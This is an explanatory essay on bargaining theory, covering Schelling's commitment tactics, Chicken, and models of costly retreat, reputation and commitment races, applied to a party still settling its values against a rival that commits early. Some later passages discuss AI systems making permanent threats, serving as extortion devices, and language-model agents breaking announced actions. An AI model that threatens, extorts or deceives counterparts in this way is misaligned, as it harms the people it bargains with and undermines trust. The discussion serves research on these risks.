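# Bargaining weakness of undecided values against rivals who commit early

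## Bargaining before values are settled

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement work out how to share the gain. A well-known finding is that a party can raise its share by giving up its freedom to accept less. For example, a union whose members will throw out any negotiator who accepts less than $2 an hour can press management harder than one whose negotiator may accept any offer.

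This is a problem for anyone who does not yet know what they want. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that people, societies and advanced AI systems should take a long time, perhaps centuries, to settle their values before they do anything permanent. If a rival binds itself to a large demand in the meantime, the party that is still thinking may have little left to decide by the time it settles its values. How serious that danger is, and what a party can do about it without rushing its values, are open questions. Work on these questions draws on game theory, moral philosophy and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

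### A division of 100 units

Suppose two parties can share 100 units of some resource, such as land, money or computing power, and both get nothing if they fail to agree on a division. One of them, the deliberator, is still working out what it values. The other, the early committer, binds itself to a demand before the deliberator has finished. The only assumption for now is that each party prefers more units to fewer.

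In this case the disagreement outcome, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal, is nothing. Both would prefer any split that gives them something, so the range of acceptable splits is very wide and there is no obvious place to stop. If they are discussing a split of 60 and 40, the one with 60 would take 59 rather than lose everything, and the one with 40 would take 39. Each knows this about the other. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote of such situations that "there is no resting place". The haggling ends when one party makes a concession, accepting less than it was holding out for, because it expects that the other will not.

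A commitment is a step that rules out acting otherwise later or attaches a penalty to it. Once others learn of it, it can change what they expect. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 on paying anything over $16,000. At $16,000 the buyer still gains $4,000. At any higher price the buyer would gain less than $4,000 and forfeit $5,000, for a net loss of more than $1,000. The buyer now won't pay more, so the seller can either take the $16,000 or keep the house.

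The early committer can do the same with the 100 units. It demands 80 and signs a contract under which it forfeits 80 units if it accepts a smaller share. Even a share of 79 would then leave it one unit worse off than no deal. The deliberator must now choose between 20 and nothing, and if it cares only about units, it takes the 20.

The contract has this effect only if the deliberator knows about it and finds it credible, meaning the deliberator has good reason to expect the committer to do as it declared. A secret contract would only take away the early committer's flexibility. Schelling also imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and everyone knows it. If each side also knows how far the other could go, bargaining becomes a contest to make the first firm offer, because the other party must then choose between that offer and no deal, and takes the offer.

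So far the early committer has only refused to accept less. A threat goes further by declaring that it will make the other party worse off than it would otherwise be unless that party concedes. Suppose the early committer could destroy something the deliberator owns outside the 100 units, called the threat target, which is worth 30 to the deliberator. The early committer would lose 5 by destroying it, but declares that it will do so unless it gets all 100 units. The deliberator's disagreement outcome drops from 0 to −30, so it would now do better to give up every unit than to refuse. Schelling points out that such a threat is odd because the threatener has no wish to carry it out, either before or after the other party refuses. Once the deliberator has refused, the early committer would lose 5 and gain nothing by destroying the target, so the threat has force only if the early committer has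 bound itself to go through with it. By contrast, a country that promises to fight if invaded is stating what it would do anyway.

### Why anyone would wait

The case for settling values slowly is that people's present moral views are probably wrong somewhere and that some mistakes will last. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there. In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, he wrote that humanity could then take its time to consider what it truly desires and which future would be best. Ord named this period the Long Reflection, and the philosopher William MacAskill has promoted the idea too. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collected advocates' guesses about how long it would last, which run from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years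 that MacAskill once floated. Hanson, an economist, doubts that anyone could hold off irreversible change for anything like that long.

An older proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), concerns AI directly. It asks what a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, ought to aim at. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Similarly, for humankind as a whole, the AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together, and then act where those wishes agree.

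Yudkowsky opposes just writing down good principles because the programmers might pick the wrong ones and leave no way to change them. Racial segregation on buses was ordinary within living memory, and some practice that seems harmless today may look as bad later. So the system should keep options open where humanity's future depends on choices people have not yet made. Where people's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

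That is sensible advice for a system that has no one to bargain with. In the 100-unit case, though, if the question is still pending when the early committer's offer lapses, the undecided side gets nothing.

Advocates of patience care most about irreversible decisions, above all value lock-in, which means fixing the values that will guide an agent or society so that later reflection cannot change them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) borrows a more graded definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say global value lock-in happens at a given moment if, before it, powerful actors might have ended up with many different values, and after it, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave that set. This includes cases where the people in charge could revise their views but never do.

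History offers few clear cases. Forethought, a research organisation, says this is because rulers die, they cannot fix what their successors will believe, and their institutions drift. New technology might remove each of these limits. A government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had strayed. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design the preferences of the next generation. A person able to edit their own mind might choose to obey a religious teacher and ensure that they keep wanting to.

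A deliberator can therefore lose its say over the future in two ways. It can fix its values too early and get them wrong, or it can concede 80 units to a rival that keeps them permanently. In the second case, however wisely it later reflects, it can decide how to use only the other 20.

### Four ways of being undecided

"Undecided" covers several conditions, and they do not all leave a party in the same position when an offer arrives.

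Fred's case is the simplest. He has values, and he would recognise them if someone explained the facts, but he does not know what they imply. A deliberator like Fred may be quite sure that it wants the units but unsure whether it wants them for forests or for hospitals. Yudkowsky's term "spread" describes a harder case, in which a person's future wants are unpredictable because they depend on who that person decides to become.

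Moral uncertainty is having some credence in several moral theories and full confidence in none. Here the deliberator knows well enough what each theory recommends. Suppose it gives 70 per cent credence to a theory on which accepting 20 units is worth 20, and 30 per cent to a theory on which giving in to a bully is a wrong that outweighs the units, for a net value of −10. The credence-weighted value of accepting is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Refusing is worth zero, so it accepts. This sum assumes that the two theories measure value on a common scale, which many philosophers dispute. But a deliberator that adopts some such rule can answer any offer promptly, without finding out which theory is true.

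A party may also be unable to rank some of its options, which differs from thinking them equally good. Suppose the early committer offers a choice of 20 units of farmland or 15 of old forest. If the deliberator were indifferent, adding a twenty-first unit of farmland would make it prefer the farmland. If it still cannot say which is better, it has no ranking of the original offers rather than considering them equal. Yudkowsky describes a related condition, "muddle", in which a person does not want a banana when given one but complains when denied it. A muddled deliberator would regret taking the 20 units as a surrender and regret refusing them as a waste, and more information about the offer would not help.

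The members of a group may each know their own minds while the group has no agreed way of turning their views into a decision. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a mild, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. If those people were the deliberator, with the 60 per cent mildly in favour of accepting 20 units and the 10 per cent fiercely against, a majority vote would accept, but a rule that weighs strength of feeling might refuse. Until the members choose a rule, nobody can state the group's position, and those who expect to lose under a given rule have good reason to resist it. The philosopher Lloyd Carr, in *Deliberation verses outcome*, starts from the common view that nobody may impose a judgment on a democratic group from outside, so its members have to reach it by deliberating together. Carr suspects that committees may find this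 very hard, perhaps impossible, in quite natural conditions.

A slow group can still bargain firmly if it settled its position before the talks began. Schelling's example is the United States government negotiating trade or aid. If the executive branch is free to make the best deal it can, its partners expect it to give way. It can hold firm if a law fixes its position and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change the law. A legislature that was still debating what it wanted could not have given its negotiators this advantage.

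### What waiting is supposed to cost

The worry is that waiting to decide means conceding to those who did not wait. The 100-unit case seems to support this. The early committer commits to taking 80. When the deliberator finishes reflecting, it can have 20 or nothing, so it takes 20 whatever it has concluded, as long as it prefers some units to none.

Those steps don't depend on the deliberator's values being undecided. A party that had settled its values completely, but had not bound itself to a demand, would face the same choice and make the same concession. Suppose instead that a deliberator had no idea what the units were for, but had publicly bound itself years earlier to refuse anything under 50. An early committer that knew this would gain nothing by demanding 80. So a party may have to fix its demands early, rather than its values.

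It is less clear how far a party can settle its demands before its values. John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. If the units are like that, a deliberator can know that more is better. But to decide how low an offer to refuse, it also has to know how bad getting nothing would be. Suppose it turns down 20 units and holds out for 50, and the early committer, whose commitment may be weaker than it looks, gives way with probability *p*. If every unit is worth the same, the gamble is worth taking when 50*p* is more than 20, so *p* must exceed 0.4. If the first 20 units keep people alive and carry nine-tenths of the value of all 50, *p* must exceed 0.9. A party that has not decided how to value the units therefore has not settled what to demand.

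The loss from waiting also varies. A deliberator that could have had an even split at the start and ends up with 20 has lost 30 units. It would have lost nothing if no rival had been able to commit, and it may lose much more if units won today help to win others later. Delay makes some bargains impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues, against the widespread view that lasting agreements should wait for reflection, that certain deals are possible only while both sides are unsure who will come out ahead, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it.

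Slowness can even protect a deliberator from threats. Schelling observes that someone who cannot understand a threat, or is too stubborn to heed it, may not be worth threatening, and that messages cannot deter someone they do not reach. This helps only if the rival notices before committing to its threat. After that, the deliberator's failure to understand the threat leaves both of them worse off.

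Hurrying is also dangerous, because the other side can reason the same way. If both sides commit to demanding 80 of the 100 units before either hears from the other, their demands total 160 and both get nothing. If each believes it must commit first, both will commit sooner than is good for them, a pattern the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

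## How committing first wins concessions

A party that commits first gains because its rival must then respond to a fixed action. The game of Chicken is a simple example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 1,000.

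Each driver does better by going straight if the other swerves, and by swerving if the other goes straight. With these numbers, going straight is the better gamble only if the other driver is more than 99.9 per cent likely to swerve. Chicken has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither driver would gain by changing only their own action. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but the payoffs don't determine which driver swerves.

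The two drivers start in identical positions. Suppose one now pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the other faces a certain loss of 1,000 by going straight and a loss of 1 by swerving, and so swerves.

The division of 100 units works the same way. Before anyone commits, every split that adds up to 100 is stable. A party should ask for 20 if it expects its rival to hold out for 80, and for 50 if it expects its rival to hold out for 50. Once the deliberator knows that the early committer has bound itself to 80, its best reply is to ask for 20, since asking for 21 would leave it with nothing.

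Schelling describes a first commitment as a kind of first move, and in a division like this one, moving first would bring the same advantage. A threat, however, requires a conditional commitment, one whose content depends on what the other party does. The early committer in the earlier example could destroy something worth 30 to the deliberator, losing 5 itself. If it destroyed the target at the outset, it would lose 5 and have nothing left to threaten. If it bound itself to leave the target alone, it would have no threat either. It has to commit to destroying the target if the deliberator refuses and sparing it if the deliberator pays.

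### Strength from having fewer options

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir, Schelling recalls hitting on the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, then gave him many examples. His 1956 essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

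Schelling's central claim is that an extra option can weaken a bargainer. People can usually ignore options they don't want, but in bargaining the other party responds to the options it knows you have. As Schelling puts it, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". He also argues that intelligence, money and physical strength don't always help a bargainer. A man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect its own taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a more capable one.

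Schelling uses a legal idea, the "last clear chance", to explain what these cases share. Before an accident, one party often loses the power to prevent it while the other still can. A bargainer who commits deliberately gives up that power, leaving the other party with the last chance to avoid the loss. Members of Congress do this when they attach an unwelcome provision to a bill at the end of a session, so that the President must sign the whole bill or lose it. Schelling suggests, half in jest, that the right of way on the road should go to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against all accidents. That driver no longer has any reason to avoid a crash, and no company will insure the second driver once the first has a policy.

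This is awkward for a deliberator, because reflection is meant to keep options open. But only some open options encourage a rival to make demands. The early committer benefits from the deliberator's freedom to accept 20 units, but not from its freedom to decide later whether to spend them on forests or hospitals.

### When backing down is costly but possible

In Schelling's imagined culture, saying "cross my heart" makes retreat impossible, but in most real negotiations a party can back down and accept a penalty. An elected leader who gives up a public demand may lose votes, a hired delegate may forfeit pay, and in many societies the person who backs down loses face. Dutta (2023) modeled bargaining with such penalties in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

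In each round of the model, the two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the total, each party gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, each party chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves over. A party that accepts incurs a penalty that grows with the amount it gives up. If both stick, neither gets anything in that round, and they make new demands in the next. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each party values units less the later they arrive.

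Suppose one party demands 80 of the 100 units and takes a penalty of 2 for every unit it gives up from that demand. If its rival asks for 50, accepting the remaining 50 means giving up 30 units for a penalty of 60, which leaves it with −10. It would rather hold out and get nothing. If the rival asks for 25, accepting 75 means giving up 5 units for a penalty of 10, which leaves it with 65. It will then back down unless it expects to do better by waiting. So the more the rival demands, the stronger the first party's commitment becomes.

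For the same reason, neither party can hold on to everything. If both expect a split of 100 to nothing, the party due to get nothing can ask for 5 instead. It won't back down, because it would face a penalty and receive no units. The other party can accept 95, or wait for the next round and get at most 100. If its penalty for conceding is one unit for each unit given up, and units in the next round are worth 80 per cent as much to it as units now, accepting is worth 90 and waiting is worth at most 80, so it accepts.

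Dutta finds that a party does better when it would lose more by backing down, which puts Schelling's idea into exact form. As these costs become very high for both sides, and if the parties know each other well enough to avoid pointless delay, only one split remains. When every unit is worth the same to both, the ratio of their shares is

x₁/x₂ = (k₁/k₂) × (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁)

where *k* is a party's cost for each unit it concedes and *δ* is what a unit in the next round is worth to it today. If both are equally patient and the first party's cost is four times the second's, the split is 80 to 20. The parties agree on this at once, so nobody actually pays the cost of backing down.

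Patience also helps. With equal costs, a party that values next-round units at 95 per cent gets 80 units against a rival that values them at 80 per cent. A deliberator that can comfortably wait for its share is therefore strong in this model, contrary to the worry about slow reflection. However, neither side has a head start in the model, and commitments last only one round, so a party can lower its demand after a failed round without penalty. Dutta illustrates this with the dispute over the waters of Canada's Arctic archipelago in the 1980s. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise, but they found more in a later round by sidestepping the sovereignty question. A patient party would not get this second chance against a rival that could bind itself permanently.

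The split also depends on what a unit is worth to each side. In an example that Dutta takes from the economist Ehud Kalai, two equally patient people with equal costs of conceding divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth $1 to both, they take 50 each. If a chip is worth $3 to one and $1 to the other, the first gets 25 chips and the second gets 75, so each receives $75. A deliberator that hasn't decided how much the units matter to it could not use this rule to work out its share.

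### Agents that look only at consequences

Dutta's parties know each other's costs and can take their time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, instead considers agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. He calls them "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than the moral theory of that name. Such an agent gives no weight to how a situation arose, so if somebody maliciously sets up a bad choice for it, the malice doesn't affect its decision.

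An agent like this makes a threat whenever it thinks the victim is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It also gives in to credible threats when conceding leaves it better off than refusing. In Kokotajlo's terms, it is both a bully and a coward. A deliberator that takes the 20 units because 20 is more than nothing is a coward in this sense.

Concern for reputation normally limits both tendencies. Even a child who thinks only of consequences will keep their lunch money from a bully if handing it over would invite more bullying. But this restraint weakens when a single encounter has very high stakes or when reputation matters little. Repeated encounters don't guarantee safety either. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, a very wide range of splits can be stable between patient parties who meet repeatedly, if each expects to be punished for departing from the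 split. The party that first commits credibly to punishing departures from its favourite split can therefore make that split the one that lasts.

When two such agents meet, each knows that whichever one learns of the other's commitment before making its own would yield. So each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. But both would choose better commitments if they first spent longer thinking about bargaining, the world and each other.

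In an invented example, two agents are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they end up in conflict. Each can commit today or study for a year first. If both study, they agree on equal shares 95 per cent of the time, so each can expect 47.5 units. If one commits to taking 80 today while the other studies, the first gets its 80 units 70 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up in conflict, so it can expect 56 units and the other 14. If both commit today, they avoid conflict only 40 per cent of the time, and each can expect 20. Committing today is better for each agent whatever the other does, since 56 is more than 47.5 and 20 is more than 14. Both therefore commit today and expect 20 units each, although each could expect 47.5 if both studied.

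Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each does best by grabbing just before the other would.

### What "first" means

The advantage of committing first depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on which commitment has the earlier date. Suppose that in January the early committer binds itself to demanding 80, and in March the deliberator, knowing nothing about this, binds itself to demanding 50. The two demands clash, and the early committer gains nothing from having moved first because the deliberator never had the chance to respond.

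A commitment can also win concessions before anyone makes it. If the deliberator can reliably predict in January that its rival will bind itself to 80 in June, and can do nothing to change this, its best reply is to settle for 20 right away. Kokotajlo therefore uses "first" and "later" for the order in which agents learn about each other, and treats clock time as only a helpful metaphor.

Schelling points out that messages cannot deter someone they do not reach. Likewise, a party can't give way to a commitment it hasn't learned of. Learning about rivals is therefore risky as well as useful for a party still deliberating about its values, because the more of their commitments it discovers before making its own, the more of them it will feel it has to accommodate.

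According to Kokotajlo, the pressure to commit early is greatest when agents bargain without contact, each working out what the other would do and acting on that. Others may then be observing an agent's reasoning and deciding accordingly, so it can't bluff, and it might persuade itself to yield if it keeps thinking. He adds that adopting an updateless policy, which an agent chooses from an earlier standpoint and keeps regardless of what it learns later, is like making many commitments at once.

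Speaking first in a negotiation is different from committing first, although it may also help. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), the AI agent that opened the talks got around 60 per cent of the points under one type of contract, but close to an even share under another.

### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo presents his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and says he isn't certain the problem is big. He answers three objections.

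One objection is that advanced AI systems wouldn't make disastrous commitments, since even a human reader can think of better ones. Kokotajlo replies that agents face pressure to commit before they have had time to become wise about commitments. They will weigh this pressure against their wish to learn more, but it will still push them to act earlier than they otherwise would. An agent may therefore bind itself while it is less wise about commitments than the people who worry about bad ones. This reply is weaker the more an agent fears a bad commitment, and an agent that can bind itself permanently has more reason for that fear than a person whose oaths can lapse.

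Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt a second objection, that threats, surrenders and costly fights will be rare among AI systems because they are fairly rare among people today. The main reason is that software may be able to commit far more easily than people can. People can't simply decide to feel a lifelong need for revenge, but an AI system might make itself punish an offence forever if it could "just alter the code". Others might also find such a commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, which gives them less reason to hold back from threats. Reputation may also restrain them less, partly because one threat could be devastating enough to settle everything, and partly because they may not expect to live among powerful rivals who prey on weakness. Lastly, people do make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority governs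 them, and Kokotajlo wants AI systems to do better than that.

In his essay, Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way of binding themselves. He imagined a society in which only the members of one cult can make binding promises and everybody knows who belongs. A member's "$16,000, cross my heart" is final, whereas an outsider who says "$19,000" is only haggling. If AI systems can commit at will and human institutions can't, humans will bargain from the outsider's position.

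*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices by carrying out complicated conditional instructions. This could help parties who don't trust each other to cooperate, but it could also make extortion easier and leave no way out when something goes wrong. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three frontier models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62 to 85 per cent of their games, though this does not show that they could bind themselves to a commitment.

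The third objection is that an AI system that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo says he hopes so but wouldn't count on it. The example above, with its invented numbers, gives a reason for his caution. Neither agent makes a reasoning error. Each picks the action that is better for it whatever the other does, and they still end up worse off than if both had waited.

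### What the advantage depends on

Committing first wins concessions only if the other party learns of the commitment, and believes it, before making its own choice. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but plans to announce it a few days later, too late to deter the attack. Announcing a commitment also doesn't make it credible. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted, over ten rounds of six games. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, and the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. A rival who knew this would have little reason to concede to an announcement alone.

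The early commitment must also be hard to undo, and contracts are easier to undo than they look. In the 100-unit case, the early committer forfeits 80 units to a third party if it accepts a smaller share. The third party expects to collect nothing, since it assumes the deliberator will take the 20. The deliberator can therefore offer the third party one unit to cancel the contract, and say that it will accept the 20 if the third party refuses. The third party does better to cancel, and bargaining resumes. Schelling points out this weakness in the house-buyer's bet and suggests betting with so many people that negotiating with them all would be too expensive.

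The other side can also weaken a commitment by argument. If a union has pledged to accept only a wage rise in line with "productivity", management may be able to show that the word has several meanings and that a smaller rise satisfies the pledge.

Committing first wins concessions only if the rival is able and willing to respond to incentives. Schelling's example is a police officer who, before speaking to the driver, writes the car's registration number on a numbered ticket that can't be erased. The driver's threats are then pointless, because the officer has nothing left to concede. The time lock on a bank vault protects the staff in the same way. A deliberator that has bound itself to refuse anything under 50 is in the officer's position, if the early committer knows about it in time. A society whose procedures are too slow to answer before an offer lapses can't respond either, even if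 it would gladly have taken the 20 units.

Finally, conflict must be worse for the victim than conceding. It need not be worse for the victim than for the party making the threat. Schelling notes that a driver in a new car can threaten to smash an old one. If the deliberator could get 25 units elsewhere when talks fail, it would turn down 20, and the early committer could demand no more than 75. A threat has the opposite effect because it makes failed talks worse for the victim.

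The deliberator must also be better off conceding than refusing. In one of Schelling's games, a threat alone fails because the victim would be no better off complying, so the threatener must also make a binding promise of restraint. Likewise, if the early committer could take its 80 units and then take the other 20, the deliberator would have no reason to concede the 80.

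## When early commitment fails or leads to conflict

Economists have found that when a commitment fails, clashes with another or is doubted, the first mover's advantage usually shrinks, and sometimes both parties end up much worse off than if they had split the units evenly.

### Commitments that clash

Suppose two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If either could see at once that the other had done this, it would have its own successor ask for the remaining 40. But verifying what another system has locked in takes time, so both may choose 60 before either learns of the other's choice. The successors then together demand 120 per cent, and neither can back down.

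The risk is greater when both systems rush to commit. If each commits to its demand on a random day of the same year and verification takes a month, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the second acts before it learns about the first. If both commit on random days in the first two months, the chance is 75 per cent.

The economist Vincent Crawford published a model of clashes like this in 1982. Each party chooses a demand and only then learns, privately, how much it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when high costs of backing down are unlikely. A simplified version of the model shows why weak commitments create this risk.

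Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and each can try to bind itself to demanding 80. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. A party whose attempt fails can accept any offer, and two unbound parties get 50 each. If both try, a party whose attempt succeeds gets 80 instead of 50 when its rival's attempt fails, but nothing instead of 20 when its rival's attempt succeeds. Trying is therefore worthwhile against a rival who also tries if 30(1 − *p*) > 20*p*, or *p* < 0.6. If attempts succeed a tenth of the time, both parties try, and both get nothing once in a hundred times. If attempts succeed nine times in ten, a party that expects its rival to try does better not to try, and usually gets 20.

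Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found in 2008 that this reason for staying out can disappear. In their model, the parties choose how much to demand and pay a small cost for committing. Each party does best to demand all 100 units, since an uncommitted rival will accept whatever is left. A party facing a binding demand for everything gets nothing whether or not it commits, so staying out saves only the small cost. But if the rival's attempt might fail, trying has a chance of winning everything. Both therefore try, and they end up in conflict with probability *p*². If attempts hold nine times in ten, the chance of conflict is 81 per cent, and each party can expect 9.5 units before paying the cost.

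If attempts to commit never fail, conflict is avoidable. One party can commit to taking everything, and the other then has no reason to pay for a commitment that could only clash with it. A small chance of failure removes this outcome, because the second party could then gain from its own commitment if the first party's attempt fails. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the result assumes parties can commit only before negotiations begin.

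A deliberator that waited instead of entering this contest would prevent the conflict and lose little, expecting 5 units instead of 9.5. But its rival could then expect 95, nearly all the gains.

Conflict in these models comes from chance or hidden information. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that when each party knows exactly what the other would lose by retreating, commitments typically affect only how the parties divide the total. In the previous section's model with publicly known costs, for example, the parties agree at once.

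### Groups in which everyone must agree

The risk of deadlock can be greater within a group. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models three or more members dividing a fixed total. In each round, every member may declare the smallest share it will vote for, and each declaration binds with a known probability. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division, and the others vote.

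A declaration may fail to bind because something undermines the reason given for it. For example, a country may insist that each nation's climate efforts be proportional to its emissions per person. If new evidence then shows that its own emissions are much higher than anyone thought, its negotiators have an excuse to agree to do more.

If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with costly delay. An equilibrium without delay exists only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If even one member can be outvoted, no equilibrium has costly delay, because proposers can leave out whoever demands the most and members compete to be included. If a deliberating society required unanimous consent to accept the 20 units, each member would have a reason to hold out, and the offer might lapse before they agreed.

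### Commitments that rarely hold

Public demands affect negotiations even when hardly anyone expects the speaker to stick to them. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that cut pensions and loosened labour rules in return for a rescue package of 86 billion euros. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why anyone makes such declarations.

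In Tatur's model, attempts to commit usually fail, and neither party can see whether the other's attempt has held. If their demands conflict, a party whose attempt failed can either insist on its demand or compromise, and if both compromise they settle between the two demands. With equal bargaining skill and attempts that hold 5 per cent of the time, each party demands 52.5 of the 100 units. If either demanded more, a rival whose attempt had failed would do better to insist than to compromise. The two parties normally settle on 50 each, and they lose everything in about one negotiation in 400.

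When attempts to commit rarely hold, the split depends on how often each side's attempts hold relative to the other's. If the early committer's attempts hold three times as often as the deliberator's, the split approaches 75 to 25 in the early committer's favor. If the deliberator cannot commit at all and its rival has even a little ability to do so, the rival can get nearly everything. Even a weak and unreliable way of sticking to a demand therefore helps a deliberator a great deal. Tatur also finds that increasing the penalty for breaking a commitment often gives a party no further advantage, as long as it sometimes faces a real penalty.

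### Pretending to be stubborn

A party that cannot commit itself may also win concessions if its rival suspects that it will never give way. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that each party has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and never accepts less. An ordinary party can make the same demand and hope that its rival takes it for a stubborn one. Each party then waits for the other to give in, and becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn the longer the wait lasts.

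In this model, a larger demand takes longer to become believable. Suppose the early committer demands 80 units and the deliberator demands 50, and each discounts future units at 10 per cent a year. The deliberator loses 2 units a year by holding out instead of taking the 20 on offer, and it would gain 30 if the early committer gave in. Waiting is just worthwhile for the deliberator if the early committer gives in at a rate of 2/30, or about 7 per cent a year. The early committer loses 5 units a year by not taking the 50 on offer and would also gain 30, so waiting is just worthwhile for it if the deliberator gives in at about 17 per cent a year.

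A deliberator that was pretending to be stubborn would therefore give in within ten years about 80 per cent of the time, so holding out that long is good evidence that it is stubborn. Holding out is weaker evidence for an early committer, because one that was pretending would give in within ten years only about half the time. If each party starts with a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, the early committer would take 28 years to become certain that the deliberator was stubborn, while the deliberator would take 69 years to become certain about the early committer.

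Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe this as a race to establish a reputation, which the slower party can only draw level in by often giving up at the start. If it doesn't give up then, its rival has much more reason to think it is stubborn. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a formula for the chance that the slower party concedes immediately:

1 − z₁ × z₂^(−λ₁/λ₂)

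Here z₁ and z₂ are the initial chances that the slower and faster parties are stubborn, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which they give in. In this example the early committer demands 80 units and concedes at once with a probability of 94 per cent. If it had demanded 60, the probability would be 60 per cent. By demanding 80, it can expect only 50 units, the same as it would have got by accepting the deliberator's terms.

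The result reverses if the deliberator has much better reason to think its rival is stubborn. If it puts the initial chance of this at 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the deliberator, not the rival, gives in at the start, again with a probability of 94 per cent. The two are evenly matched when it puts the chance at about 16 per cent.

If both parties demand 80 units, an ordinary party on either side can expect the equivalent of only 20 units today, because delay uses up the rest. Abreu and Gul find that this waste disappears as stubborn parties become very rare, if a wide enough range of stubborn demands is possible. The more patient party then gets more, as in the earlier model with costs of backing down. For example, a party that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year gets 75 units against one that discounts it at 15 per cent. Patience helps a deliberator only if the units are still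 there and nobody can seize them while it waits.

To benefit, however, the deliberator has to stick to a demand. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an earlier result by the economist Roger Myerson about bargaining between a party that might be stubborn and one that certainly isn't. If both are patient, the possibly stubborn party gets almost everything it demands, even if the other is more patient. A deliberator that tells everyone it has not decided what share it would accept puts itself in the position of the party that certainly isn't stubborn.

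In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in a laboratory. Some participants copied the inflexible demands that the experimenters had introduced, while others made accommodating demands from the start.

### How people use an unbreakable commitment

Chlaß and Miettinen tested what people do when a commitment always holds and the other side always learns of it. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In each pair, a proposer suggested a division and a responder stated the smallest amount they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

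A third of the students played this basic game. Another third played a version in which the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount, and the proposer saw that amount before making an offer. In a third version, both players committed at the same time and then saw each other's commitments.

If both players care only about money, the proposer should take nearly everything in the basic game. When the responder can commit, the responder should refuse anything below 10 euros, and the proposer should settle for 2. In the third version, proposers should not commit, since they can wait to see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that amount.

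No responder committed to 10 euros. Responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, close to an even split and much less aggressive than the proposers' demands in the basic game. When both sides could commit, proposers also did, contrary to the prediction, and by the last rounds nearly everyone chose 5 or 6.

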